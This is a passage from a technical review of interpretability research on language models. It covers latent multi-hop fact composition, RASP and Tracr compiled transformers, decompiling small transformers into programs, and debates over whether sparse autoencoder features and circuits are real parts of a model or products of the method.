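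These are mainly failures of routing. The models could give opposites when asked in ordinary language, but didn't treat the two symbols together as a cue to apply both operations. Even examples with the intermediate step written out didn't reliably help, because the models could match a skill to the wrong step. Liu and colleagues got better results by rewriting each simple example as a combined example with a marked gap for the other step, which showed where each skill belonged without teaching a new one.

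### Questions answered without written reasoning in 2026

Training a moderately large model on ordinary text doesn't guarantee that it can combine facts internally. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to 1 trillion tokens. Every model scored at least 99.1% on one-step questions about birth years when the prompt contained no background text. On two-step versions, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and most models scored close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the largest models' advantage.

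The strongest models of 2026 do much better. In September 2026, Rohan Subramani tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 questions that required an immediate answer. OpenAI's records of the runs showed no reasoning tokens. One question asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor was the one after whom a city's airport is named, and different versions identified the city in different ways:

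| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but for the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but for the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Astra almost certainly knows that Einstein was born in Ulm, so if the steps succeeded or failed independently, the last two versions should have had nearly the same accuracy. But adding this one easy step reduced accuracy from 62% to 20%. The difficulty seems to depend on the length of the chain as well as on the separate facts. Each version was asked 20 or 50 times, so these percentages measure how reliably the models answer these particular questions, not multi-step questions in general.

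Subramani estimates that Astra can combine four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. One proposed reason is that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers more than once. A result from a late layer could then reach an early layer on the next pass, which would help with the timing problem. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also proposes looping as a remedy, because looping makes representations more similar across layers.

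This explanation is uncertain. Subramani reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence rather than looping, and in September 2026 Sebastian Raschka still described accounts of Astra's architecture as rumours. If Astra is looped, its success is weaker evidence about how well standard transformers combine facts.

### Do models have to combine skills?

A more general argument for composition, noted by Liu and colleagues, is that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially, so a model can't learn each one individually. Arora and Goyal developed this idea in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023). In a related test called Skill-Mix, a model must write a short text on a chosen topic that demonstrates several randomly chosen skills, such as using a metaphor or a particular kind of argument.

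Suppose there are 100 skills and 100 topics, and each request combines five skills with one topic. There are about 75 million ways to choose the skills, so there are about 7.5 billion possible requests. Now suppose that each skill and each topic appears in one passage out of 100, all independently. The five skills and the topic in a given request would then occur together in one passage out of a trillion. A training set of 100 billion passages would contain an average of 0.1 matching passages per request, so most requests would have no matching passage to copy.

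This is a good argument that a model which does well on such requests can do more than reproduce combinations from its training. It is a weaker argument that the model reuses the same internal parts, because a network could contain several versions of each skill and still handle far more combinations than it has seen. For example, the networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to do two additions learned addition twice. Many of the skills can also appear one after another in the text, so the model may not need to pass the result of one to the next.

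The argument is also much weaker for short combinations. Under the same assumptions, two skills and a topic would occur together in 100,000 passages. Two-step questions about well-known facts are closer to this case. For example, a model that links the Eiffel Tower to Paris can name the capital of the country containing the tower without first identifying the country as France.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues tried to exclude shortcuts of this kind. One example question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" because her name often appeared near that country's in training, or because the United States is a common answer. The researchers therefore removed questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared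 together in training.

In tests first published in 2024, the best models combined the facts 80% of the time when the intermediate result was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. The result for countries is good evidence that models can combine facts without a memorised shortcut. The difference is harder to explain, but training may have included far more examples that start from a country than from a year. This would fit the finding that a second step works best when it resembles second steps seen in training.

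### What answers can show about parts

A correct answer to a combined question doesn't show that the model used the same parts it uses for each step alone. It may have memorised the answer, guessed from common associations, or used a second copy of one of the parts. Testing with invented facts rules out memorisation of the combination, but the model could still be using a second copy.

A wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks one of the steps. Changing the wording, the instructions, the layout of the examples or the way the model learned a fact can turn failures into successes. Even if the model still failed after all these changes, it could have every step but fail to connect them.

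A model's specific mistakes are often more informative than its accuracy. A model that answers "Denmark" instead of "Copenhagen" has probably completed the first step. One that gives the opposites of two words but does not swap them has probably recognised only one of the operations. We would learn much less from a random answer about where the process stopped.

A stronger behavioural test would be to change one fact and check which other answers change. Suppose researchers train a model to give 1950 as Scorsese's birth year, using training data that doesn't mention his films. If the model then gives 1950 as the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear*, that would be good evidence that both answers depend on the same stored fact. If it still gives 1942, it may have stored the answer to the film question separately, or the training may have stored the new date in a form that the second step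 can't use.

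## Programs compiled into transformers and extracted from them

A short computer program explains a task in terms of known parts about as completely as possible, because each line shows which familiar operation is applied to which earlier results. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced a language for such programs called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. Researchers can now turn RASP programs into working transformers and, for some small trained transformers, recover a program from the weights.

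### Writing a program for a transformer

A RASP program begins with two sequences, the tokens in the text and their positions, counted from 0. It builds new sequences of the same length using three main operations:

- An elementwise operation calculates a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP block does.
- Select compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, such as having the same token. This corresponds to a head's attention pattern.
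- Aggregate averages a sequence over the marked positions. This corresponds to the information a head brings to each position.

For example, this program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the string "xacx", it works like this:

| Position | Token | is_x | Positions selected | frac_prevs |
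|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2/4 |

The attention head has to come after the MLP block here, because it averages values the block computes. Weiss and colleagues use dependencies like this to work out how many layers and heads are enough for a program. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

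Weiss and colleagues combined these operations into programs for sorting, finding the most frequent tokens and checking nested brackets. This alone doesn't explain how trained models do those tasks, just as knowing that a chip can be built from NAND gates doesn't explain how that chip works. We would learn much more if we found that trained transformers run the same short programs.

Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted size on eight tasks. The best model reached at least 99.5% accuracy on seven of them, but its attention clearly matched the program on only one, counting how often each token occurs when the text begins with a start marker. Their sorting program needs two layers, yet models with only one layer averaged 99.0%. These models seem to have counted each kind of token and written them out in order, which was possible because there were few kinds. When Weiss and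 colleagues also trained models to imitate the program's attention on three of the harder tasks, the models learned similar patterns and were over 99% accurate. Transformers can therefore run these programs, but ordinary training often produces a different solution.

### Compiling programs with Tracr

Weiss and colleagues worked out the layout of a transformer for each program but not its weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that produces the weights too:

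1. It draws a graph of the program's operations and works out which values each one could produce.
2. It turns each elementwise operation into an MLP block and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head, using a library of hand-built blocks.
3. It arranges these in layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
4. It gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream and writes out the weights.

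The compiled version of the program above has a residual stream with 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs. The first MLP block writes is_x, and the second attention block writes frac_prevs. The first attention block and the second MLP block do nothing and are there only because attention and MLP blocks have to alternate.

Researchers can use a compiled model to check an interpretability method against a known answer, as Jonas and Kording did with a microprocessor. If a method identifies the first attention block of this model as important, the method is wrong. Lindner and colleagues note that other researchers have already used Tracr to test a method for finding circuits automatically.

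However, passing such a test is only a minimum requirement, because compiled models are unusually easy to interpret. Each variable has its own dimensions throughout the network, whereas a trained model probably packs many features into the same dimensions. Compiled attention heads divide their attention equally among the positions they select and give almost none to the rest. Compiled models have no layer normalisation, and RASP can't express a component that only makes some tokens more likely, as many components of real circuits do. A method could rely on these properties to succeed on compiled models and then fail on trained ones.

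Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing their residual streams into fewer dimensions. They reduced the example's 14 dimensions to six with almost no loss of accuracy. The compression mostly gave separate dimensions to the variables the task needs and discarded the input dimensions for irrelevant letters.

The compressed model for a sorting program was also almost perfectly accurate, but its activations no longer matched those of the original model. The original model had a separate dimension for each place in the sorted list, while the compressed model seemed to store the place as a single number. Researchers who treated the original program as the exact answer would have marked a correct description of the new encoding as a mistake.

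Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, compiled about 533,000 random programs and trained a transformer to predict each program from its compiled weights. On 1,000 new programs, 73% of its answers did the same thing as the original program. But the decompiler had about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it could decompile, and it was trained only on compiled weights, which are mostly zeros. Weights from ordinary training are dense and have no such obvious structure.

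*InterpBench* (2024) trains transformers to implement known circuits instead of writing their weights directly. It contains 86 models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on the names circuit in GPT-2 Small. Each is trained so that swapping activations between inputs has the effect expected from the known circuit. The units outside that circuit are also trained, to stop them from doing the task in some other way. The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinary models than compiled weights do.

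These networks are better tests of interpretability methods, but they can't show whether ordinary training produces programs, because their creators trained them to match a program. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cautions that findings about compiled models may not apply to naturally trained ones.

### Turning a trained transformer into a program

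There is reason to expect programs in models that are trained on short inputs and still work on longer ones. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) introduced a restricted version of RASP to study this kind of generalisation, and conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that short programs in this language can solve. A rule such as "find the matching token and copy what follows" works at any length, whereas patterns tied to particular positions probably won't.

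In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that generalise in this way contain such programs. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers, each on a single task. The models had one to four layers and one to four heads per layer, and were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150.

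Their method first rewrites the whole model as a program. In the first layer, the vector at position i is the sum of a token part, E t_i, and a position part, P p_i. Here t_i and p_i have a 1 in the entry for the right token or position and 0 everywhere else, and E and P are the model's embedding matrices. If M is the matrix a head uses to compare positions i and j, its attention score is

(E t_i + P p_i)ᵀ M (E t_j + P p_j)
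= t_iᵀ(EᵀME)t_j + t_iᵀ(EᵀMP)p_j + p_iᵀ(PᵀME)t_j + p_iᵀ(PᵀMP)p_j

Each of the four terms becomes a select operation. People can read these matrices directly, because EᵀME has a row and a column for every token. If the entry in row "9" and column "10" is large, a 9 attends strongly to an earlier 10. The program's aggregate operation uses the same softmax weighting as a real attention head, so it can take unequally weighted averages.

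Huang and colleagues continue in this way through the layers, keeping a separate variable for every path information can take. The program reproduces the model exactly if a fixed linear operation can replace each layer normalisation.

The programs become very long. With four heads per layer, each layer keeps every variable and adds four new versions of it. Splitting the MLP block into a separate function for each variable then doubles the total. The number of variables grows from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 over four layers. In the last layer, four heads each compare all pairs of 2,000 variables, which takes 16 million select operations in total. The full program for one such model has 16,201,616 lines.

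The second step is to prune it. Huang and colleagues attach a trainable gate to each connection. The gate can replace the information passing through with a constant. They train the gates to preserve the model's output with as few connections as possible. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they prune connections between whole components first, then individual paths, and finally the comparisons inside each head.

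Finally, they try to replace the remaining learned matrices and functions with primitives from a small hand-made library, which includes "same token", "previous position", equal attention to everything, and an operation that keeps only the largest entry of a vector. They count decompilation as successful if a pruned program matches the model on at least 90% of inputs. An input matches only if the outputs agree at every position the task tests.

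The 16,201,616 lines came from a model that finds the most frequent letter in a string, and pruning cut them to three. A head attends equally to every position, which gives the proportion of each letter. The program uses these proportions as logits, so it outputs the most common letter. For a one-layer model trained on the same task, the program started at 56 lines and ended up equivalent to the three-line one.

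### Which models contained short programs

Huang and colleagues tried many settings for each task and kept the model that did best on long inputs. Besides algorithmic tasks such as sorting, they used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For these, the model has to list every symbol that could come next.

| Type of task | Generalised to longer inputs | Decompiled | Did not generalise | Decompiled |
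|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks on which no model generalised were copying strings with repeated symbols, adding binary numbers, and working out whether a string has an even number of 1s.

Models that generalise are much more likely to be decompilable, but there are exceptions in both directions. For each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random starting point. One task is to give the more common digit in each of three interleaved strings of 0s and 1s. None of the ten models trained on it reached 90% accuracy on the longest inputs, but two could be decompiled into programs. On a copying task, all ten models generalised but only seven could be decompiled.

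Decompilation might fail on the other models only because the program has to reproduce their erratic behaviour on long inputs. Huang and colleagues tested this on six models that did almost perfectly on inputs of up to 50 tokens but badly on longer ones. When they compared the program and the model only on the shorter inputs, three of the six became decompilable. The other three still weren't, so high accuracy on a task doesn't guarantee that this method can extract a program from the model.

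Decompilation can also fail because of the method itself. In the five formal languages where a model generalised but decompilation failed, the model depended on the non-linear part of layer normalisation, which the method removes. One of these languages consists of brackets nested up to three deep. Decompilation worked for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12, and the depth-4 program would handle depth 3 if its limit were changed. So the task has a short program, but either this model didn't use it or the method couldn't find it.

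#### Counting with averages

The depth-4 program also shows how a model can count using only averages. The text begins with a start marker that occurs exactly once, so when a head spreads its attention evenly, the marker's share equals one token's share. After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, there are four tokens including the marker. The head puts 50% of its attention on opening brackets, 25% on closing brackets and 25% on the marker. The difference between opening and closing brackets is 25 percentage points, which is one token's share, so one bracket is still open.

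An MLP block uses these proportions to determine which symbols can come next. It allows an opening bracket if fewer than four brackets are open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the string if none are.

In 2021, Weiss and colleagues suggested, based on their own programs, that markers could help transformers count in this way. Tracr's operation for counting selected positions also relies on a start marker. It is encouraging that ordinary training produced a trick people had already worked out from the architecture.

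### Copying and sorting

If no token in a string occurs twice, the program for copying it consists entirely of library primitives:

1. At each position, record the previous token.
2. Find the position whose recorded token is the same as the current token, and fetch the token at that position.
3. Output the token.

Suppose the string is 14 23 6 9 and the model has just written 23. The 6 in the original string has a record that the token before it was 23, so the model fetches 6. This is induction, the mechanism researchers found by hand in language models. The library contained the operations that induction needs, but nobody specified this combination. The final program solved the task almost perfectly and matched the model's outputs on 94% of inputs.

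The sorting program is also easy to read, but its main operations aren't in the library. When the model sorts 10 15 4 9 and has just written 9, its single head attends most to numbers slightly larger than 9, so it attends more to 10 than to 15. The MLP block then turns this mixture into a clear choice of 10. If there is no larger number, the attention spreads out and the MLP block outputs the end marker.

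The RASP program that Lindner and colleagues compiled for sorting works quite differently. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller and uses that count as the number's place in the sorted list. The one-layer models that Weiss and colleagues trained appear to have used a third method, based on how often each token occurs. The form of the output probably explains part of the difference, because Huang and colleagues' model writes one number at a time, while the others produce the whole sorted list at once. Even so, we couldn't work out which of these operations to look for just from knowing that a model can sort.

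Across all the programs that Huang and colleagues publish, library primitives replaced 34% of select operations, 30% of the operations that produce logits, and 19% of MLP operations. People still have to interpret the remaining operations, which are the majority of each type, from their inputs and outputs.

The library is small, so these percentages might rise if it had more entries. "Attend to larger numbers" is a reasonable entry to add, since a program for counting from one number up to another also uses it. But if researchers added an entry for every operation that didn't fit, they could eventually describe any program using the library without explaining anything. A new entry is useful only if it also helps explain other tasks.

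#### Two ways to combine the same information

In another copying task, single symbols can repeat but pairs of neighbouring symbols can't, so the model has to match the last two symbols to find its place. Huang and colleagues decompiled one model at two points in training and found different programs.

The earlier program makes two comparisons, one for the current symbol and one for the symbol before it, and adds the scores. The position that matches on both gets the highest total. In the later program, an MLP block combines three neighbouring symbols into one variable, and the head compares these combinations. The variable needs a separate entry for every possible combination, which means at least 4,096 entries for the 16 ordinary symbols.

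Both versions of the model were at least 99.7% accurate on the longest inputs. Further training had replaced a simple sum with a more complicated operation, without any visible benefit. Someone who knew the parts and assumed the model combined them in the simplest way would have been right only about the earlier version.

All ten models trained to find the most frequent letter produced the same program, although pruning had left seven different graphs of connections. Unlike the graphs, the program doesn't specify which heads and layers perform the operations, so this agreement is encouraging for a catalogue organised by function. However, several programs can fit a single network, so finding a readable one doesn't prove that it is the only correct description.

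### From small models to language models

These experiments are the most direct evidence that ordinary training can produce a mechanism made almost entirely of familiar operations and an explicit rule for combining them. They don't show whether one model would reuse the same parts for many tasks, because each model learned only one task. Several of the copying programs include a previous-token operation, but these programs come from separate networks. The models also didn't have to choose between tasks, so the programs contain very little of the routing that makes language models hard to explain.

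The method as it stands would also be hard to apply to a large model. The matrices are readable when the vocabulary has about 150 tokens, but with 100,000 tokens, each matrix comparing tokens with tokens would have ten billion entries. The method also assumes that the model stores positions as GPT-2 does, which most newer models don't. Layer normalisation may be less of an obstacle. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuned GPT-2 models performed almost as well without its non-linear part.

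Huang and colleagues think a simple program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, because the model's training data includes so much grammar, factual knowledge and other material. They suggest that a language model might still contain short programs for particular algorithmic tasks, but they haven't tested this.

They are optimistic mainly because induction heads exist in real language models and do essentially the same thing as the extracted copying program. But induction is a favourable example, since researchers had already found it and described it in simple terms. When a language model does arithmetic, some neurons each respond to a simple numerical pattern, and these look much less like a short program. If a model relies on many such patterns instead of one procedure, a method like this would probably fail even if the model usually gets the right answer.

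### Networks trained to be decomposable

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) trains transformers under constraints that make it possible to translate their weights directly into Python programs. The networks use discrete values and discrete attention, and each head writes to its own part of the residual stream instead of adding to a shared total.

These constraints make learning harder. According to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), such networks have difficulty with long inputs and with finding concise programs. A network that is a program by construction can therefore still be hard to understand if the program is needlessly long.

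Researchers at OpenAI used a looser constraint in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned the models to find the circuit for each of several simple tasks, such as closing a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. In that circuit, one unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Detecting, classifying and copying are operations we could describe without naming the task.

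These models are closer to ordinary language models than Huang and colleagues' networks are, because they learned from real code rather than a single artificial task. But making the weights sparser made the models less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers couldn't yet keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

It is also hard to know how much of the clean structure comes from the constraint. A network with few connections has to use simple circuits, whereas an ordinary network can spread the same computation over many units. The OpenAI researchers reported early attempts to link a sparse model's activations to those of an existing dense model, so that changing a readable unit in the sparse model would have the corresponding effect in the dense one. Without such a link, the circuits explain only the sparse model, not the dense models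 people normally use.

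## Whether primitives belong to the network or to the method

Researchers have described language models in terms of attention heads, neurons, learned features and lines of a program, and each choice of unit gives a different list of parts. One argument against a catalogue of primitives starts from this variety:

1. A catalogue explains how a model works only if its entries are real parts of the model.
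2. Researchers get different entries when they change their method, its settings or its random starting point.
3. The entries may therefore be products of the method.

The second premise is the easiest to test, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* already provides some support for it. In that paper, the circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped less than the circuits that one of those methods found for different tasks.

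### Changing the random seed

A sparse autoencoder learns a list of features, called its dictionary, from which it rebuilds a layer's activations. A number called the seed determines the random weights it starts from. If the features are parts of the language model, changing the seed shouldn't change the features much.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and kept the data and its order the same. Each feature has one direction that detects it and another that adds it back to the reconstruction. They paired the features of two dictionaries to make these directions as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared only if both directions led to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

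By this measure, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the features still appeared in only one dictionary.

Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a short description of it predicted well where it would be active. Its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. A clear label is therefore weak evidence that a feature belongs to the model. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more worrying result, in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained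 ones on several standard evaluations. Researchers could still distinguish the two by using the features to control a specific task.

The seed results have at least two explanations that don't make the features artefacts. One is that the dictionaries were trained too little. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap after longer training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matching features rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million. But even the dictionary trained on the least data preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, so a dictionary can preserve predictions without containing the same features.

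The other explanation is that different runs describe the same space with different axes. Two maps might contain the same information even though one gives positions in kilometres north and east and the other in kilometres north-east and north-west. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tested this on artificial data with 80 features that had independent directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. With a new seed, the 80 reappeared almost every time and the 20 only about a quarter of the time. However, the unstable features from different seeds covered more similar regions than we would expect by chance. If the same is true of language models, some catalogue entries should be planes or larger spaces instead of single directions.

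### Changing the size of the dictionary

If a dictionary lists the model's own parts, a larger dictionary should add the missing parts and leave the rest unchanged. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), mainly on GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units can't be broken into smaller ones).

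One test of completeness inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half its size.

Other features in the larger dictionaries resembled several smaller-dictionary features, as if the autoencoder had combined them. To show why this might happen, Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and shape, needs two active features to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. Training rewards the autoencoder for using few features at a time, so it may learn "blue square" even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

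A second autoencoder, trained on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary, split a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with E. These smaller features don't fully replace the originals, because they account for only 55% of the variation in the directions.

Splitting can also occur when the data contains no finer features. Shi and colleagues describe artificial data with exactly two true features, for which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features scores better on the training objective than the best dictionary of two. This supports the second premise more strongly than the seed results do, because more data could make seeds agree but wouldn't fix an objective that gives the wrong dictionary a better score. The narrower features that appear in attribution graphs when researchers use a larger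 transcoder could have the same cause.

### Features that survive a change of method

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that all this variation is compatible with a fixed set of underlying features. They assume that a model represents an input x as

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

where a₁ is a feature's direction, z₁(x) is how active that feature is, and at most K of the M features are active at once. They prove that if the inputs contain a rich enough variety of combinations, any dictionary that describes every input exactly with fewer than M features must sometimes use at least 2K of them at once.

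They illustrate the idea with someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word, but describing a tree on its own now takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". This creates pressure to keep separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

Peng and colleagues also prove that a dictionary too small to hold every feature should still recover the most common ones, provided that researchers choose a suitable limit on how many can be active. They tested three predictions on two embedding models, which turn text into vectors instead of generating more text:

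- Features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had counterparts in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072.
- Dictionaries for different collections of text should share features. They shared between 26% and 59%. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most, gave a median of 1% and a maximum of 15%.
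- A general feature that disappears through splitting should return in a large enough dictionary. Recovery of a feature for the prefix "a" got worse as the dictionaries grew, and then improved again.

The last result partly supports the critics. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use more features at once, so a setting of the method apparently caused the splitting.

The first two results are good evidence that dictionaries don't depend entirely on their settings. But 70% of 4,096 features is about 2,900, or roughly 2% of the largest dictionary, and their survival is little evidence about the rest. All the dictionaries also came from one type of autoencoder, which could produce the same mistakes at every size. The comparison with PCA shows why agreement between repeated runs isn't enough. PCA normally gives the same result each time it runs on the same dataset, so it would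 easily pass a test with different seeds, but its results hardly match across datasets.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

Circuits and algorithms have a similar problem, even in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then looked for every explanation in terms of logic gates:

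1. Run each possible circuit on its own, and keep the ones that always give the right answer.
2. For each neuron in a circuit, list every logic gate that fits its activations.
3. Keep the combinations of gates that fit together and produce XOR.

They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

An even smaller network shows how one neuron can fit two gates. Suppose the inputs are A and B, and

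h₁ = A + B
h₂ = max(0, A + B − 0.5)
output = 3h₁ − 4h₂

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Each neuron has three levels of activation but a logic gate has only two values, so we have to choose the level at which a neuron counts as "on". If h₁ is on from 1 upwards and h₂ is on only at 1.5, then h₁ is an OR gate (at least one input is 1), h₂ is an AND gate (both inputs are 1), and the network computes "OR but not AND". If h₁ is instead on only at 2 and h₂ is on from 0.5 upwards, then h₁ is the AND gate and h₂ is the OR gate, and "OR but not AND" still gives the right output for every input.

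We can test the two readings with an intervention. We give the network one 0 and one 1, but replace h₁ with 2, its value when both inputs are 1. If h₁ is OR, it was already on, so the output should stay at 1. If h₁ is AND, the replacement turns it on, so the output should change to 0. The network's output is 3 × 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 4. If we count any output above 0.5 as 1, only the reading of h₁ as OR is right.

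Swaps like this rule out many explanations, but they don't always leave just one. Méloux and colleagues used them to test two algorithms for XOR on their own network. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons.

Some of this variety may come from the network itself. A network can have several ways to reach the same answer, as GPT-2 Small does with its backup heads, in which case more than one circuit is correct. Redundancy is a less convincing explanation for incompatible descriptions of the same neuron.

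It is hard to say whether the problem is better or worse in a language model. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. But training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks, but they also do far more tasks.

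### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

Another approach is to start with an algorithm and look for its variables in the model. Researchers use a mapping to translate a hidden state into the algorithm's variables, swap one variable for its value on another input, and translate the result back. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, they conclude that the model implements the algorithm. The mapping is usually linear, which in practice means a rotation of the hidden state.

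Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, because any algorithm for a task then fits any network that does the task. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, including that different inputs always produce different hidden states and that, for each possible output, every layer has some hidden state that leads to it. Roughly, the hidden state then identifies the input, so a complicated enough mapping can itself contain the algorithm's answer for every possible swap and supply a state that produces it, even if the network doesn't use that algorithm.

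Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice, using the names task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second. With a flexible mapping, the swaps worked 100% of the time even in models with random weights, which can't do the task.

Two safeguards helped distinguish the network's primitives from the method's. Linear mappings were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's progress during training. The flexible mapping failed on test sentences with names absent from the data used to fit it.

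Much of the better evidence for primitives has these safeguards. Feucht and colleagues swapped the results of additions along linear directions, and the lookup feature that changed the year in the *Polymer* citation also appears in ordinary sums. But restricting the mapping to linear functions assumes that the model stores information in linear form, and Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards that assumption but can't formally justify it. Even linear mappings were sometimes more accurate than the model, so they may have learned part of the task too.

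### Finding the same step with different units

If the parts in a catalogue are artefacts of one method, a very different method shouldn't lead to the same explanation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used ordinary MLP neurons with no learned dictionary. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form, as in "the parents are". Circuits made from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

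Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than learned features, which Arora and colleagues attribute partly to where researchers took their measurements. Circuits built from the neurons' activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLP block's output. A more accurate way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap. The apparent need for learned features, at least on this task, therefore came partly from the method.

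Arora and colleagues also repeated the experiment on cities, states and capitals that Lindsey and colleagues had done with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found small sets of neurons that represent the intermediate steps, such as going from a city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the answer. The two teams found the same step in different models using different units, which is good evidence that the step is real but doesn't show which units belong in the catalogue. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, most of the important neurons also differed from one prompt to the next.

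Researchers can also decompose a model's weights, which are the same for every text, whereas activations depend on the texts researchers choose. Shi and colleagues classify weight decompositions as a separate family of methods. Decomposing weights removes one source of arbitrariness, but researchers still need a rule for choosing among the endless ways to write a matrix as a sum of other matrices. One such rule is to use as few pieces as possible on each input. A poor rule could favour the wrong pieces, as it can with sparse autoencoders.

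### When two explanations are equivalent

Some apparently different explanations may really be the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Their test can compare two models without anyone having to say what either interpretation is:

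1. Make variants of each model that do the task in the same way, for example by altering components outside its circuit.
2. Compare one model's internal representations with those of its own variant and with those of the other model.
3. Repeat this many times in both directions, and find the share of comparisons, p, in which a model is closer to its own variant.
4. Calculate the score 1 − |2p − 1|.

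If p is 0.5, a model's own variants are no closer to it than the other model is, and the score is 1. If its own variants are always closer, the score is 0.

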